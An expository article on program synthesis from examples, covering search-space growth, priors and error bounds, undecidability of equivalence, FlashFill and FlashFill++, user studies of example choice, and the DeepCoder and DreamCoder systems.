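# Machine discovery of algorithms from examples: program synthesis and the automation of software research

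## What it means to find a program from examples

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program that behaves in a required way. Someone supplies a specification, which is anything that indicates the required behaviour, and the system searches for code that meets it. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes the classical form of the problem, in which the specification is a logical formula and the program must be written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language designed for one kind of task. For example, a formula for the larger of two numbers x and y could require the result to equal x or y and to be no smaller than either. This determines the right answer for every pair of numbers. Alonzo Church posed a version of the problem in 1957, for circuits rather than programs.

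Programming by example is the branch of program synthesis in which a system receives pairs of inputs and outputs, with no description in words, and returns a program. It serves the many people who can give examples of what they want but can't write the code. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) mentions a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look but can't write the code to reformat it. The best-known product of this kind is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel.

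### Three settings

Examples are one of several kinds of specification, and what can go wrong depends on the kind. In setting A, nobody has written the function down, and the examples define it. For instance, a user types "Lovelace, A." next to "Ada Lovelace" and expects the system to reformat the next thousand names the same way. The evaluator, the automatic procedure that runs a candidate program and reports whether it meets the specification, can compare outputs only on the example pairs. Checking the output for any other input requires an oracle, a source that gives the correct output for any input, and often the only oracle is the user. The aim in setting A is generalisation, or correct behaviour on inputs that were not among the examples.

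In setting B, a program that computes the function already exists, and the aim is to find a faster one. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop takes about n additions, whereas the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. The slow program gives the right answer for any input, so the evaluator can use it as the oracle and produce as many correct input-output pairs as time allows. It remains uncertain whether the fast program agrees with the slow one on every input.

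Setting C provides only a score. A delivery company can measure the length of any route that a program proposes, but it has no list of shortest routes to compare with. Chaudhuri's wider formulation of synthesis, in which the system looks for a program that minimises a cost function, covers this case. Formally it covers setting A too, since the number of examples that a program gets wrong is also a cost. But a program that matches every example in setting A may still be the wrong program, whereas in setting C a better score is what the company asked for. The remaining questions in setting C are whether route length is what the company really cares about, and whether the program will do as well on next month's addresses as on those in the test.

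### Many programs fit the same examples

Setting A has a difficulty that more computing power cannot remove. Suppose a user provides the first three lists in this table and their outputs.

| Input | Reverse the list | Sort from largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] | [3, 2, 1] |
| [4, 7] | [7, 4] | [7, 4] |
| [5] | [5] | [5] |
| [2, 9, 4] | [4, 9, 2] | [9, 4, 2] |

Both programs are short and fit all three examples, but they give different outputs on the fourth list. The user could add that list as an example to eliminate one of them, but many other programs would remain. For every whole number k, there is a program that reverses its input except on the list [1000], where it returns [k], and all of these programs fit the three examples. Chan and Cotterell note that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs that differ on other inputs.

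### The number of programs

Even if a user could say exactly which of the programs that fit the examples was the right one, the system would still have to find it. The search space is the set of all programs the system could return. For example, a program in a small language might be a sequence of operations on a list, such as reversing it, sorting it or dropping its first element. If the language has k operations, there are kⁿ programs of length n, because each of the n steps can be any of the k operations.

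With k = 20 this gives 3.2 million programs of length 5, about 10¹³ of length 10 and about 3 × 10¹⁹ of length 15. A machine that tests a million programs per second would need three seconds for the first set, four months for the second and a million years for the third. The formula is more complicated for real languages, where operations take arguments and nest inside one another, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with length.

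Using fewer operations makes the search much faster. With ten operations instead of twenty, there are 10¹⁰ programs of length 10, and the same machine can check them all in under three hours. This is the main practical reason to use a domain-specific language. The drawback is that the search can't find a program the language can't express, however simple that program would be to write in another language.

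Some search methods are more efficient than writing out every sequence. Chaudhuri's survey describes top-down enumeration, which starts from an unfinished program, fills in its gaps according to the grammar of the language, and drops any branch that provably cannot meet the specification. Bottom-up enumeration combines small programs into larger ones. When several small programs give the same outputs on the examples, it can keep just one of them, so it doesn't need to store both a program that reverses a list twice and one that leaves the list unchanged. Other methods mutate and recombine a pool of candidates, or translate the whole problem into a constraint for a logical solver. Each method can make it feasible to find programs that are some number of operations longer, but in general none eliminates the exponential growth of the search, and finding longer programs requires more guidance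 about where to look.

### Priors, and what they buy

Most readers will have dismissed the programs with a special case for [1000] without asking why. Such a preference, held before seeing any examples, is called a prior. Every system that learns from examples needs one. Even a system that returns the first program it finds that fits the examples has an implicit prior, set by the order in which it searches.

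A simple prior comes from composing programs at random. Each step draws one of the twenty operations on the menu, and a coin toss then decides whether to stop. A particular program of n operations has probability (1/20)ⁿ × (1/2)ⁿ, or 40⁻ⁿ, and the probabilities of all programs add up to 1. If the menu contains "reverse" and "sort from smallest to largest", reversal takes one operation, while sorting from largest to smallest takes two (sort, then reverse). Reversal therefore starts out forty times as probable. The three examples don't change that ratio, because both programs fit them. An example that pairs [2, 9, 4] with [9, 4, 2] would reduce the probability of reversal to zero, however high it had been. For programs without randomness, Bayesian updating just removes the programs that fail an example and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

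The preference for reversal came as much from the choice of available operations as from the rule about length. If the designer had made "sort from largest to smallest" a single operation and left reversal to a longer construction, the same rule would have favoured sorting. A domain-specific language is itself a rather blunt prior, since it gives zero weight to any program it cannot express. Chaudhuri defines an inductive bias as a preference order among hypotheses, and counts constraints on the language among the ways of supplying one.

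How much a prior is worth can be made exact in one case. Fix a prior p over programs. Draw N inputs at random from some distribution, and obtain the target function's output on each. Chan and Cotterell, adapting a result that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every program f that agrees with the target on all N inputs satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

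where error(f) is the probability that f and the target differ on a fresh input from the same distribution.

The proof starts with a single program f with error ε, which agrees with the target on one random input with probability 1 − ε and on all N with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Nε). If ε exceeds the right-hand side of the bound, this probability is below δ × p(f). The chance that at least one such program passes the test is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is at most δ because the priors sum to at most 1. Allowing every program the same chance of passing would not work, because there are infinitely many programs and the sum would be infinite. The bound instead allows each program a chance proportional to its prior, so a less plausible program needs more evidence.

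A program with p(f) = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, has a weight between those of seven-operation and eight-operation programs under the coin-tossing prior above. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ) = 27.7 + 3.0 = 30.7. The bound on the error is then about 31% for N = 100 and about 1% for N = 3,000.

The error bound for a hundred tests is high because it has to account for the number of programs searched. A single program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred random tests, but a search through 2⁴⁰ equally likely programs, all with that error rate, would find about 6.5 billion that passed. The bound holds for all surviving programs at once, so the system may choose any of them after seeing the data. Requiring greater confidence raises the bound only slightly. At N = 3,000, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 1.0% to just under 1.2%.

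The bound is also of no practical use with three examples. At N = 3 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees only that the error is at most 99.9%, even for a program with a prior probability of 1. Systems that succeed with so few examples do so because their priors match what people tend to want. That match is an empirical fact about people and tasks, which no theorem of this kind can establish. The guarantee holds under any prior fixed in advance, but a bad prior increases the number of examples needed for a given error bound.

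The other condition, random sampling, is easy to break because users choose their examples, often the first few rows of a column. The error also counts only inputs that the distribution produces, so a program that crashes on the empty list can have an error close to zero if empty lists are very rare. The same problem arises in Chan and Cotterell's evaluation, where a tool that actively searches for counterexamples may find one on an input that their distribution rarely generates.

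### Why systems test instead of proving

No general procedure can determine from the texts of two programs whether they always give the same output. So even in setting B, where both programs are available to inspect, inspection cannot always replace sampling.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. This is the halting problem, and it also rules out a general test of whether two programs are equivalent. Take any program P, and build from it a program Q that accepts a number x, runs P for x steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. Q always finishes, and P never stops if and only if Q is equivalent to the program that returns 0 for every input. A general test of equivalence would therefore decide whether P stops. Henry Gordon Rice's extension of this result, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide any question about what programs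 compute, as opposed to how they are written, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Like most of the field, Chan and Cotterell replace equivalence with agreement on a finite sample of inputs. Because a candidate program might never finish on some test input, they also set a time limit and treat exceeding it as a special error output.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every pair of programs, but some pairs can still be proved to agree. Mathematical induction shows that the loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2 agree for every n. Some restricted kinds of program, such as finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory), do have a general test. Solvers for linear arithmetic can confirm that "if x ≤ y then y, else x" meets the formula for the larger of two numbers for all integers x and y. If the inputs are few enough, trying them all is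 also a proof. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and checking them at a million per second takes a little over an hour. The same check for a 64-bit number would take about 585,000 years.

### Early work

The theory of these difficulties predates most of the systems. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed giving each sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the programs that produce it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Sequences that a short program can produce start out as more probable. He presented few rigorous results, and he discussed how far the predictions depend on the choice of machine, the same issue as the choice of menu above. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because that would again require knowing which programs stop.

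In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learning from an endless sequence of examples. His learner tries to identify a language, meaning a set of strings, and makes a new guess after each example. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are correct and never change. Gold found that a learner told whether each string belongs to the language can identify every context-sensitive language, a large class, but a learner shown only strings that belong cannot identify even all the regular languages, the much smaller class that finite automata recognise. This is because strings that belong to the language can never contradict a guess that is too broad. Angluin later established exactly which families of languages can be learned from such positive examples, and her result showed how limited they are, as *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts.

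Programming by example has the advantage that a correct output for an input rules out every other output. A learner can go through a list of programs that always finish and return the first one that fits all the input-output pairs seen so far. If the list contains a correct program and every input eventually appears, the learner will settle on a correct program, but it cannot detect when this has happened.

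The two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) addresses the size of the search for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Among other results, Levin states that each of these problems has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small additive term, but he does not describe the algorithm. He later traced the idea to constructions by Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, and Schmidhuber notes that Levin also credited Adleman with similar ideas.

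The method, now known as universal search, proceeds in phases. Each phase runs all sufficiently short programs, gives each a share of time that halves with every extra bit of length, and checks their outputs. The next phase doubles the total time. The search eventually runs the fastest solver to completion, slowed by a "constant factor" that depends on the solver's length and not on the size of the problem. For a 40-bit solver that needs one second, the search can take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years.

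In the 1970s, people who wanted working systems relied instead on what they knew about programs in LISP, a language built around lists. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described a system called GAP that inferred the function "obviously" intended by a single input-output pair. To choose that function, GAP drew on built-in knowledge of how people program in LISP. Shaw and colleagues (1975), in *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples*, likewise used heuristics to infer certain recursive programs from single pairs.

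Summers's THESYS, described in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (1977), was more systematic. It first worked out the computation that turns each example's input into its output. It then derived the conditions that decide which computation applies, and finally looked for a recurrence that links the computations. Suppose the examples turn [ ] into [ ], [a] into a, and [a, b] into [[a], [b]]. The two-element computation wraps the first element in a list and then applies the one-element computation to the rest. The one-element computation is related to the empty case in the same way. The resulting recursive program wraps the first element, applies itself to the rest, and stops at the empty list. This method doesn't have to search through kⁿ programs because it involves hardly any search, but it only works when the examples' computations follow such a pattern.

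Ehud Shapiro's book *Algorithmic Program Debugging* followed in 1983. Chan and Cotterell cite it as an early example of what became the usual compromise, which is to search only within a hand-designed language.

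## FlashFill: spreadsheet edits learned from one or two examples

FlashFill makes the same compromise, using a language built for editing short text. Its designer, Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research, studied help forums for spreadsheet users and found that people mostly described the edit they wanted by giving examples. In one thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from longer entries. An expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first "]" and failed on a row without a bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen and failed on a row where a name contained one. The third worked. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described a system that does the expert's job in such exchanges. Microsoft shipped it in Excel 2013, and *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* (Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2015)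 called it a first mass-market product.

### The language

A FlashFill program builds its output by joining pieces of text. Each piece can be a constant, a substring of an input cell, or the output of a loop. The program defines a substring by its start and end positions. A position can be a fixed count from either end of the cell, or the first, second or last place where the text on the left matches one pattern and the text on the right matches another. Patterns are sequences of tokens, such as a run of digits, a run of capital letters or a hyphen. For example, the program that extracts "3.6 OZ" from "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ" copies everything from just before the first number to the end.

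A loop repeats an expression, increasing a counter each time, until the expression no longer applies. For example, repeating "copy capital letter number w" for w = 1, 2, 3 and so on turns "Principles Of Programming Languages" into "POPL". When a column mixes several formats, conditions at the top level determine which program to use.

The language has no arithmetic, its patterns cannot contain alternatives such as "a digit or a hyphen", and the system does not look for loops inside loops. These limits let the system list every pattern that fits around a given position.

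FlashFill shortens its search mainly by using the fact that joining text is easy to undo. Infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 7, but every piece joined to make an output of n characters must be one of the n(n + 1)/2 stretches of that output. FlashFill can therefore work backward from the output to find what could have produced each part, instead of generating programs until one gives the right answer.

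### Storing every program that fits

Suppose a user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". The output has 11 characters, so FlashFill builds a graph with 12 nodes, one for each position before, between or after the characters. An edge runs from each node to every later one, giving 12 × 11/2 = 66 edges, and each edge represents the stretch of output between its two positions. Each path from the first node to the last is one way to cut the output into pieces. Each of the ten gaps between characters can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

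The system then labels each edge with every expression that produces its stretch of text. All 66 edges get that text as a constant. Twenty of them get nothing else, because their text includes the full stop, which doesn't occur in the input. The other 46, for "A" and the 45 stretches of " Lovelace", also get expressions that copy the text from the input. If all the ways of copying a stretch count as one, the 1,024 paths give 59,049 programs.

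The true number is far larger, because each copy can be described in many ways. In the input, "Lovelace" starts after four characters, after the first space, before the last run of letters and before the last capital. With 20 descriptions of the start and 20 of the end, there would be 400 ways to copy the word. But any start can go with any end, so the system only needs to store the 40 descriptions. When several tokens match the same parts of the input, it also stores them as a single group.

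The set of all programs in a language that fit the examples is called a version space, and the graph is a compact way of storing one. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) reports that, in an extension that can look up values in tables, the structures contained 600 symbols on average and typically represented about 10²⁰ expressions.

### What a second example removes

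Now the user adds "Grace Hopper" → "G. Hopper". The new output has 9 characters, so its graph has 10 nodes, 45 edges and 256 paths. To find the programs that fit both examples, FlashFill intersects the two graphs. Each node of the combined graph is a pair of positions, one from each output, which gives 12 × 10 = 120 nodes. Each edge pairs an edge from one graph with an edge from the other, which gives 66 × 45 = 2,970 candidate edges.

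The label on a combined edge contains only the expressions that appear on both original edges. A constant stays if the two stretches of text are identical, as with the full stop. A copy stays if the same description of its start and end selects the right text in both inputs. The system discards edges with empty labels, and every remaining path from the first pair to the last is a program that fits both examples. The programs below all fit the first example.

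| Program | Output for "Grace Hopper" |
|---|---|
| Constant "A. Lovelace" | A. Lovelace |
| Constant "A. ", then the last word | A. Hopper |
| First character, ". ", then everything after the fourth character | G. e Hopper |
| First character, ".", then everything from the first space | G. Hopper |
| First character, ". ", then the last word | G. Hopper |
| First character, ". ", first letter of the surname, constant "o", rest of the surname | G. Hopper |

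The second example rules out the first three programs. The last program still fits only because both surnames happen to have "o" as their second letter, and it would turn "Alan Turing" into "A. Toring". If the user had chosen Turing as the second example, that would have ruled out the last program but not the one that always starts its output with "A. ".

Sometimes no program without conditions fits all the examples. A column of phone numbers may contain "323-708-7700", which should stay as it is, and "235 7654", which needs the area code 425 in front. FlashFill then sorts the examples into groups, merging groups as long as one program still fits the merged group, and looks for a test on the input that tells the groups apart. Here it can test whether the entry contains three numbers. If it finds no such test, it checks whether a single example might be a mistake. One user had typed "Kimberley,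 J." for Kimberly Jones, and the system asked whether she meant "Kimberly, J."

### Ranking the survivors

FlashFill must choose one of the surviving programs to fill the other rows. Gulwani ranks them by a version of Occam's razor that puts programs with fewer pieces first. Copying text from the input ranks above inserting a constant, because text that the user meant as a constant is unlikely to also occur in the input. One long copy ranks above several pieces joined together. Positions described by the surrounding text rank above fixed character counts, and tokens that cover more characters, such as letters, rank above narrower ones, such as capital letters.

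These preferences rank the program that inserts an "o", which has five pieces, below the two sensible surviving programs, which have three each. The number of pieces is not a sufficient guide, though, because after the first example the program with the fewest pieces, only one, prints "A. Lovelace" in every row.

The preference for fewer pieces can also favour the wrong program. Given the single example "(425)-706-7709" → "425-706-7709", one program joins two copied pieces, "425" and "-706-7709". The program the user wants ranks lower because it needs five pieces, the three copied numbers and two constant hyphens between them. The two-piece program fails on "510.220.5586", which has no hyphens to copy, so an example in that format would eliminate it.

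To help the user find such errors, the system runs all the surviving programs on every row. Where they disagree, it fills in the top-ranked program's answer and highlights the cell. For "Mary Ann Evans", the two sensible surviving programs in the table give "M. Ann Evans" and "M. Evans", so the system would highlight that cell. The user can then pick another answer or type a new one, and the system learns again with the extra example.

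Gulwani aimed only for the right output on the rows in the spreadsheet, which doesn't always require the right rule. A colleague, Ben Zorn, wanted to count visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". FlashFill had no token for that word, but it found a program that kept the links with at least six slashes, and in his data these were exactly the picture pages. That is good enough for a one-off task, but the program would keep the wrong links if new data included another folder with pages nested as deeply.

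On more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team, the prototype took less than 0.1 seconds on average and never needed more than four rounds of interaction. Gulwani found no task expressible in the language for which it failed to find the right program. The tasks it couldn't do were mostly ones the language couldn't express, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

### FlashFill++ and the cost of a larger language

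Ranking cannot help when the language does not contain the right program. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a tool given "nov" → "November" may turn "jan" into "Janember". Capitalising the input and adding "ember" fits the example, and a language that cannot represent months contains no better program.

The successor system, FlashFill++, has more than 40 operators, including some for dates and numbers, whereas the original had three that act directly on strings. The change was meant partly to make the generated code easier to read. To get "D" from "David Walker", the original system's Python code searched for a run of capital letters, while the new system's code just takes the first character. A participant in an earlier study had said that code this hard to read was impossible to trust, even when it gave the right results on the examples.

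Many of the new operators are hard to invert. If the output is the time window "12PM - 3PM", the input could have been any of 10,800 times, counted to the second. FlashFill++ handles this with "cuts", functions that the language's designer writes to narrow down the values to consider, based on the input. A cut here could propose only the times that appear in the input. However, cuts may exclude some correct programs. The designer can also give some operators precedence over others, so that the system tries the lower-precedence ones only when the higher-precedence ones yield no program. This shortens the search and helps rank the candidate programs. From one example, FlashFill++ learned to turn an emergency-call record containing "2015-12-11" and "13:34:52" into the weekday and the three-hour window.

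### Two measures of success

Li and Ellis (2024) report in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* that the version of FlashFill built into Excel for Mac solved 33% of a set of hard text-editing problems. They report about 100% for FlashFill++, but the two figures measure different things.

The 33% is generalisation accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if the program the system chose gives the correct output on every held-out test input. The figure for FlashFill++, reported by its developers, is oracle accuracy. It counts a problem as solved if the system found any correct program, even if it ranked a wrong one higher. After the single example "Ada Lovelace", the graph already contains the program the user wants, so FlashFill would succeed by this measure however badly it ranked that program.

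The comparison therefore doesn't show that FlashFill++ is three times as good for a user, who has no such oracle. Li and Ellis give both figures for only one system, a language model they fine-tuned, which scored 82% on generalisation and 88% on the oracle measure. The gap for FlashFill++ could be smaller or much larger, depending on its ranking.

### The examples people choose

Benchmarks come with preselected examples. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked 39 people to write their own examples for six list operations. Fourteen had no background in computer science and 25 were computer science students. Each could give up to ten examples per operation, without seeing what any system learned from them. The researchers then trained five synthesizers on each person's examples: three based on logic programming, one Bayesian system designed for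 lists, and one language model trained on code. They recorded the best accuracy among the five on 2,000 test cases, where the default accuracy was 50%.

| Operation | No computer science background | Computer science students |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest element | 96% | 79% |
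| Remove the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Decide whether the list is sorted | 85% | 74% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to the default of 50%, which the averages don't show. If every set had done one or the other, the 66% average would mean that about a third of the students had successfully taught the removal of the first k elements.

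An expert who knew how the synthesizers worked wrote a set of examples that reached 100% on every operation, often with fewer examples than participants used. For the largest element, the expert used three, while participants averaged between six and seven. The choice of lists made the difference. One participant illustrated "last element" with two lists of length four, and a synthesizer learned to return the fourth element. The expert used a single list of length six, because "return the sixth element" takes longer to express in the synthesizer's language than "return the last". Another participant gave three sorted lists that began with 0 or 1 and an unsorted one that began with 3, so a synthesizer learned that a list is sorted if its first element is less than 2.

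Some people also misunderstood the task, for example by keeping the first k elements instead of removing them. Even after the researchers removed the faulty examples, accuracy remained below 100% for most operations. Randomly generated lists worked better than lists written by people in several comparisons, most clearly when the synthesizers saw only two examples.

Hocquette and colleagues conclude that examples from non-experts are typically insufficient. The evidence is strongest for sorting, where only three of the 39 participants enabled any system to learn a perfect program, and weakest for counting elements. The setting was harder than Excel's, because a FlashFill user sees the filled column and can correct it. The study tested only unaided examples, so it doesn't show how much that correction would help.

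### Asking a question instead

A system can also choose what the user should clarify. *Fast and Reliable Program Synthesis via User Interaction* (2023) presents a method that prompts the user for the additional examples most likely to shorten the search. On 30 data-science benchmarks, the method made synthesis six times faster on average. The user still has to work out the correct output for each example, which is laborious for a large table or a crowded photograph.

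Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, replace the extra examples with multiple-choice questions. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own and provides one edited picture. She is the only person smiling in it, the only blonde and the one furthest to the left, so the edit also fits programs that leave only smiling people, only blondes or only the leftmost person unblurred. The system, Socrates, presents a question about who should stay unblurred in an imagined photo. In this photo, Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost, person X is leftmost and smiling but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. The answer "Only Alice" selects the program she wants, "Alice and X" the one based on smiling, "Alice and Y" the one based on hair, and "None of the above" the one based on position.

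To build such a question, Socrates first searches for conditions under which pairs of candidate programs must behave differently. It picks a simple condition that separates as many pairs as possible, groups the programs by what they would do, and merges the groups into at most four answers of similar size. A language model then puts the answers into words. A question's power is the share of candidates it eliminates in the worst case, 1 − max |Hᵢ|/|H|, where H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ is the subset that agrees with answer i. Alice's question scores 3/4 on the four programs. If every question split the candidates evenly four ways, five questions would single out one program among 1,000, since 4⁵ = 1,024.

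In tests on tables, structured data files, image editing and image search, Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier question-asking methods failed on up to 36% of them. Barnaby and colleagues also report that users answered its questions 38% more accurately. Unlike Gulwani's highlighted cells, the questions can distinguish programs that agree on all the available data. But the method assumes that the intended program is among the initial candidates. Even "none of the above" in Alice's question stands for a particular program, so if she had wanted a rule that was not among those candidates, choosing that answer would have led to the wrong program.

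## DreamCoder: learning which programs to try and which parts to reuse

Gulwani designed FlashFill's language, search and ranking by hand for one kind of task, and someone would have to repeat that work for each new domain. Two later systems, DeepCoder and DreamCoder, learn part of the design from practice problems. Both learn which operations to try first, and DreamCoder also adds new operations to its language.

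### DeepCoder: guessing the parts

Examples often contain clues about the program that produced them. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) gives the input [−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11] and the output [−12, −20, −32, −36, −68]. The output numbers are all negative, divisible by four and in decreasing order. The program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies each by four, sorts the results and reverses them.

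DeepCoder uses a neural network to pick up such clues. Its language has 34 building blocks: 15 list functions, such as "sort" and "filter", and 19 small functions to plug into them, such as "multiply by four" and "is negative". To get training data, the researchers enumerated programs in this language, ran them on generated inputs and recorded which building blocks each program contained. Given five examples of a new task, the trained network estimates, for each building block, the probability that the program contains it. An ordinary search then has to find the order of the blocks and their arguments.

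The search method that gained most from these estimates, "sort and add", starts with only the most probable functions and adds the next most probable whenever it fails. Balog and colleagues assume that searching programs of length T with C available functions takes time proportional to Cᵀ. If a five-step program uses only functions from the network's top eight, searching with one function, then two, and so on up to eight takes at most 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … + 8⁵ = 61,776 units of time. A full search with all 34 functions takes 34⁵, or about 45 million, which is 735 times as long. If the network ranks a needed function too low, the search takes longer but can still succeed.

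The main experiment in *DeepCoder* (2016) used 100 test programs of length five, from about 10¹⁰ possible programs, and a network trained on programs of length four. The baseline searches ordered functions by how common they were overall. The table shows the time limit per task at which each search solved a given share of the tasks.

| Search | Share solved | Without network | With network | Speed-up |
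|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and add | 20% | 8,181 s | 9 s | 907× |
| Sort and add | 40% | over 10,000 s | 264 s | over 37× |
| Sort and add | 60% | over 10,000 s | 4,640 s | over 2× |
| Depth-first | 20% | 163 s | 24 s | 6.8× |
| Depth-first | 40% | 2,887 s | 514 s | 5.6× |
| Depth-first | 60% | 6,832 s | 2,654 s | 2.6× |

The 907-fold speed-up is for the easiest fifth of the tasks and for a search that was very slow without the network. The best search with the network was about 18, 11 and 2.6 times as fast as the best search without it. The experiment also counted a task as solved once a program fit the five examples, so it did not test whether the programs generalised.

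Balog and colleagues acknowledge that their examples, which used integers up to 256 in size, were probably more informative than typical ones, and that DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems on programming competition websites. *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017), which introduced the competing system Neo, reports that a reimplementation of DeepCoder solved 32% of a set of list problems built from programs with at least five components.

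Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the whole program, as language models now do, but it matched the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. Later work continued to combine prediction with enumeration. DeepSynth, a general-purpose tool, compiles a domain-specific language into a grammar and uses learned predictions to guide the enumeration of programs in that language.

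### DreamCoder's three phases

DeepCoder's language never changes, so a program that needs fifteen steps stays fifteen steps long however well the network predicts. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that extends its language as it learns. The system starts with basic operations and, typically, 100 to 200 training tasks. It then repeats three phases, whose names come from "wake-sleep" learning, an older method for training neural networks.

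In the wake phase, DreamCoder takes a batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them. The network reads a task's examples and assigns probabilities to programs, and the search tries the most probable ones first. DreamCoder keeps up to five solutions for each task.

In the abstraction phase, it looks for parts that these solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions. Later functions can call earlier ones.

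In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains the network. Half of the training tasks are replays of real tasks it has solved. It invents the other half by composing random programs from its library and running them on inputs from the real tasks. A few hundred real tasks are too few to train a large network, but the system can invent an unlimited number. The invented tasks also become more useful as the library grows. In a drawing domain, most early invented programs drew simple line segments, while later ones combined learned shapes into complex figures.

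The network learns to predict the most probable program that solves an invented task, which may differ from the random program that produced it. This matters because many programs do the same thing, such as x, x + 0 and 0 + (x + 0), and a search that tries them all wastes time. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in a revised version of *DreamCoder*, tested this on a small language for addition. Additions of zero made up 37.4% with the older training target and a separate probability for each operation, but 2.5% with the new target and probabilities that depend on the surrounding operation.

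### Turning two programs into one function

Ellis and colleagues illustrate the abstraction phase with two programs in a basic form of LISP. The first doubles every number in a list and the second subtracts one from every number. With English names for the operations, they look like this:

```
(recur (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty
     (join (+ (first xs) (first xs)) (self (rest xs))))))

(recur (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty
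     (join (- (first xs) 1) (self (rest xs))))))
```

`rest` takes everything after a list's first element, `join` puts an element in front of a list, and `empty` is the empty list. The symbol `λ` introduces a function's inputs, and `recur` lets the function call itself under the name `self`. Both programs change the first element and then apply themselves to the rest, stopping when the list is empty.

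The common part surrounds the part that differs, so it isn't a single block of text that the system could cut out. DreamCoder first rewrites "first element plus first element" as a doubling function applied to the first element, and does the same for subtraction. The two programs then differ only in which function they apply, so the system can make that function an input:

```
map = (λ (f) (recur (λ (self xs) (if (empty? xs) empty
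        (join (f (first xs)) (self (rest xs)))))))

(map (λ (n) (+ n n)))
(map (λ (n) (- n 1)))
```

Counting every symbol except parentheses and the "map =" label gives these totals:

| | Tokens without map | Tokens with map |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of map | 0 | 17 |
| Double each number | 17 | 6 |
| Subtract one from each | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 29 |

Adding `map` would increase the total from 17 tokens to 23 if the doubling program were the only one. With two programs, it saves 4 tokens, and a third program that adds one to every number would take 6 tokens instead of 16.

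The hard part is finding the right rewriting. Even 5 + 5 can become a function of x applied to 5 in four ways, with the body x + x, x + 5, 5 + x or 5 + 5. DreamCoder limits rewriting to three steps, but that still allows about 10¹⁴ rewritings of the list programs. Like FlashFill, it stores the alternatives in a graph that shares their common parts. A graph with a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute, can represent all 10¹⁴.

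DreamCoder's actual objective uses probabilities instead of token counts. For tasks with exact outputs, and leaving out some smaller terms, it chooses the library D that minimises

λ × Σ size(f) + Σ min [−log P(ρ | D)].

The first sum covers the functions f in the library, and λ (unrelated to the symbol in the programs) sets the penalty per unit of their size. The second sum covers the tasks. For each task, ρ ranges over rewritings of the solutions already found, and P(ρ | D) is the probability of getting ρ by composing library functions at random. Longer programs generally have lower probabilities, so they add more to the sum. Storing every solution whole in the library would make the second sum small but the first large. The full objective also adds up the probabilities of the stored solutions for each task and includes a fixed penalty for each adjustable weight in the random composition.

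### Why shorter programs are easier to find

In the earlier example of 20 operations and a million tests per second, searching all programs of length 10 took about four months. Suppose one new library function shortens the solution from ten steps to six. There are now 21 operations to choose from, but only 21⁶, or about 86 million, programs of length 6, and the same machine can test them all in a minute and a half.

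The new function slows the search for any task that doesn't need it, because it adds more programs to try. With 21 operations instead of 20, there are 1.6 times as many programs of length 10. Ellis and colleagues describe search difficulty as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is program size and breadth is the number of likely choices at each step. The library reduces depth but increases breadth, and the network reduces breadth by assigning most choices a low probability.

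The compression objective is also closely related to search time. At most 1/p programs can have a probability of p or more, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. A search that tries the most probable programs first therefore reaches a program with probability p within 1/p attempts. Each bit removed from −log₂ p halves this limit. DreamCoder makes its old solutions faster to find again by compressing them, but the library speeds up new tasks only if those tasks need the same parts.

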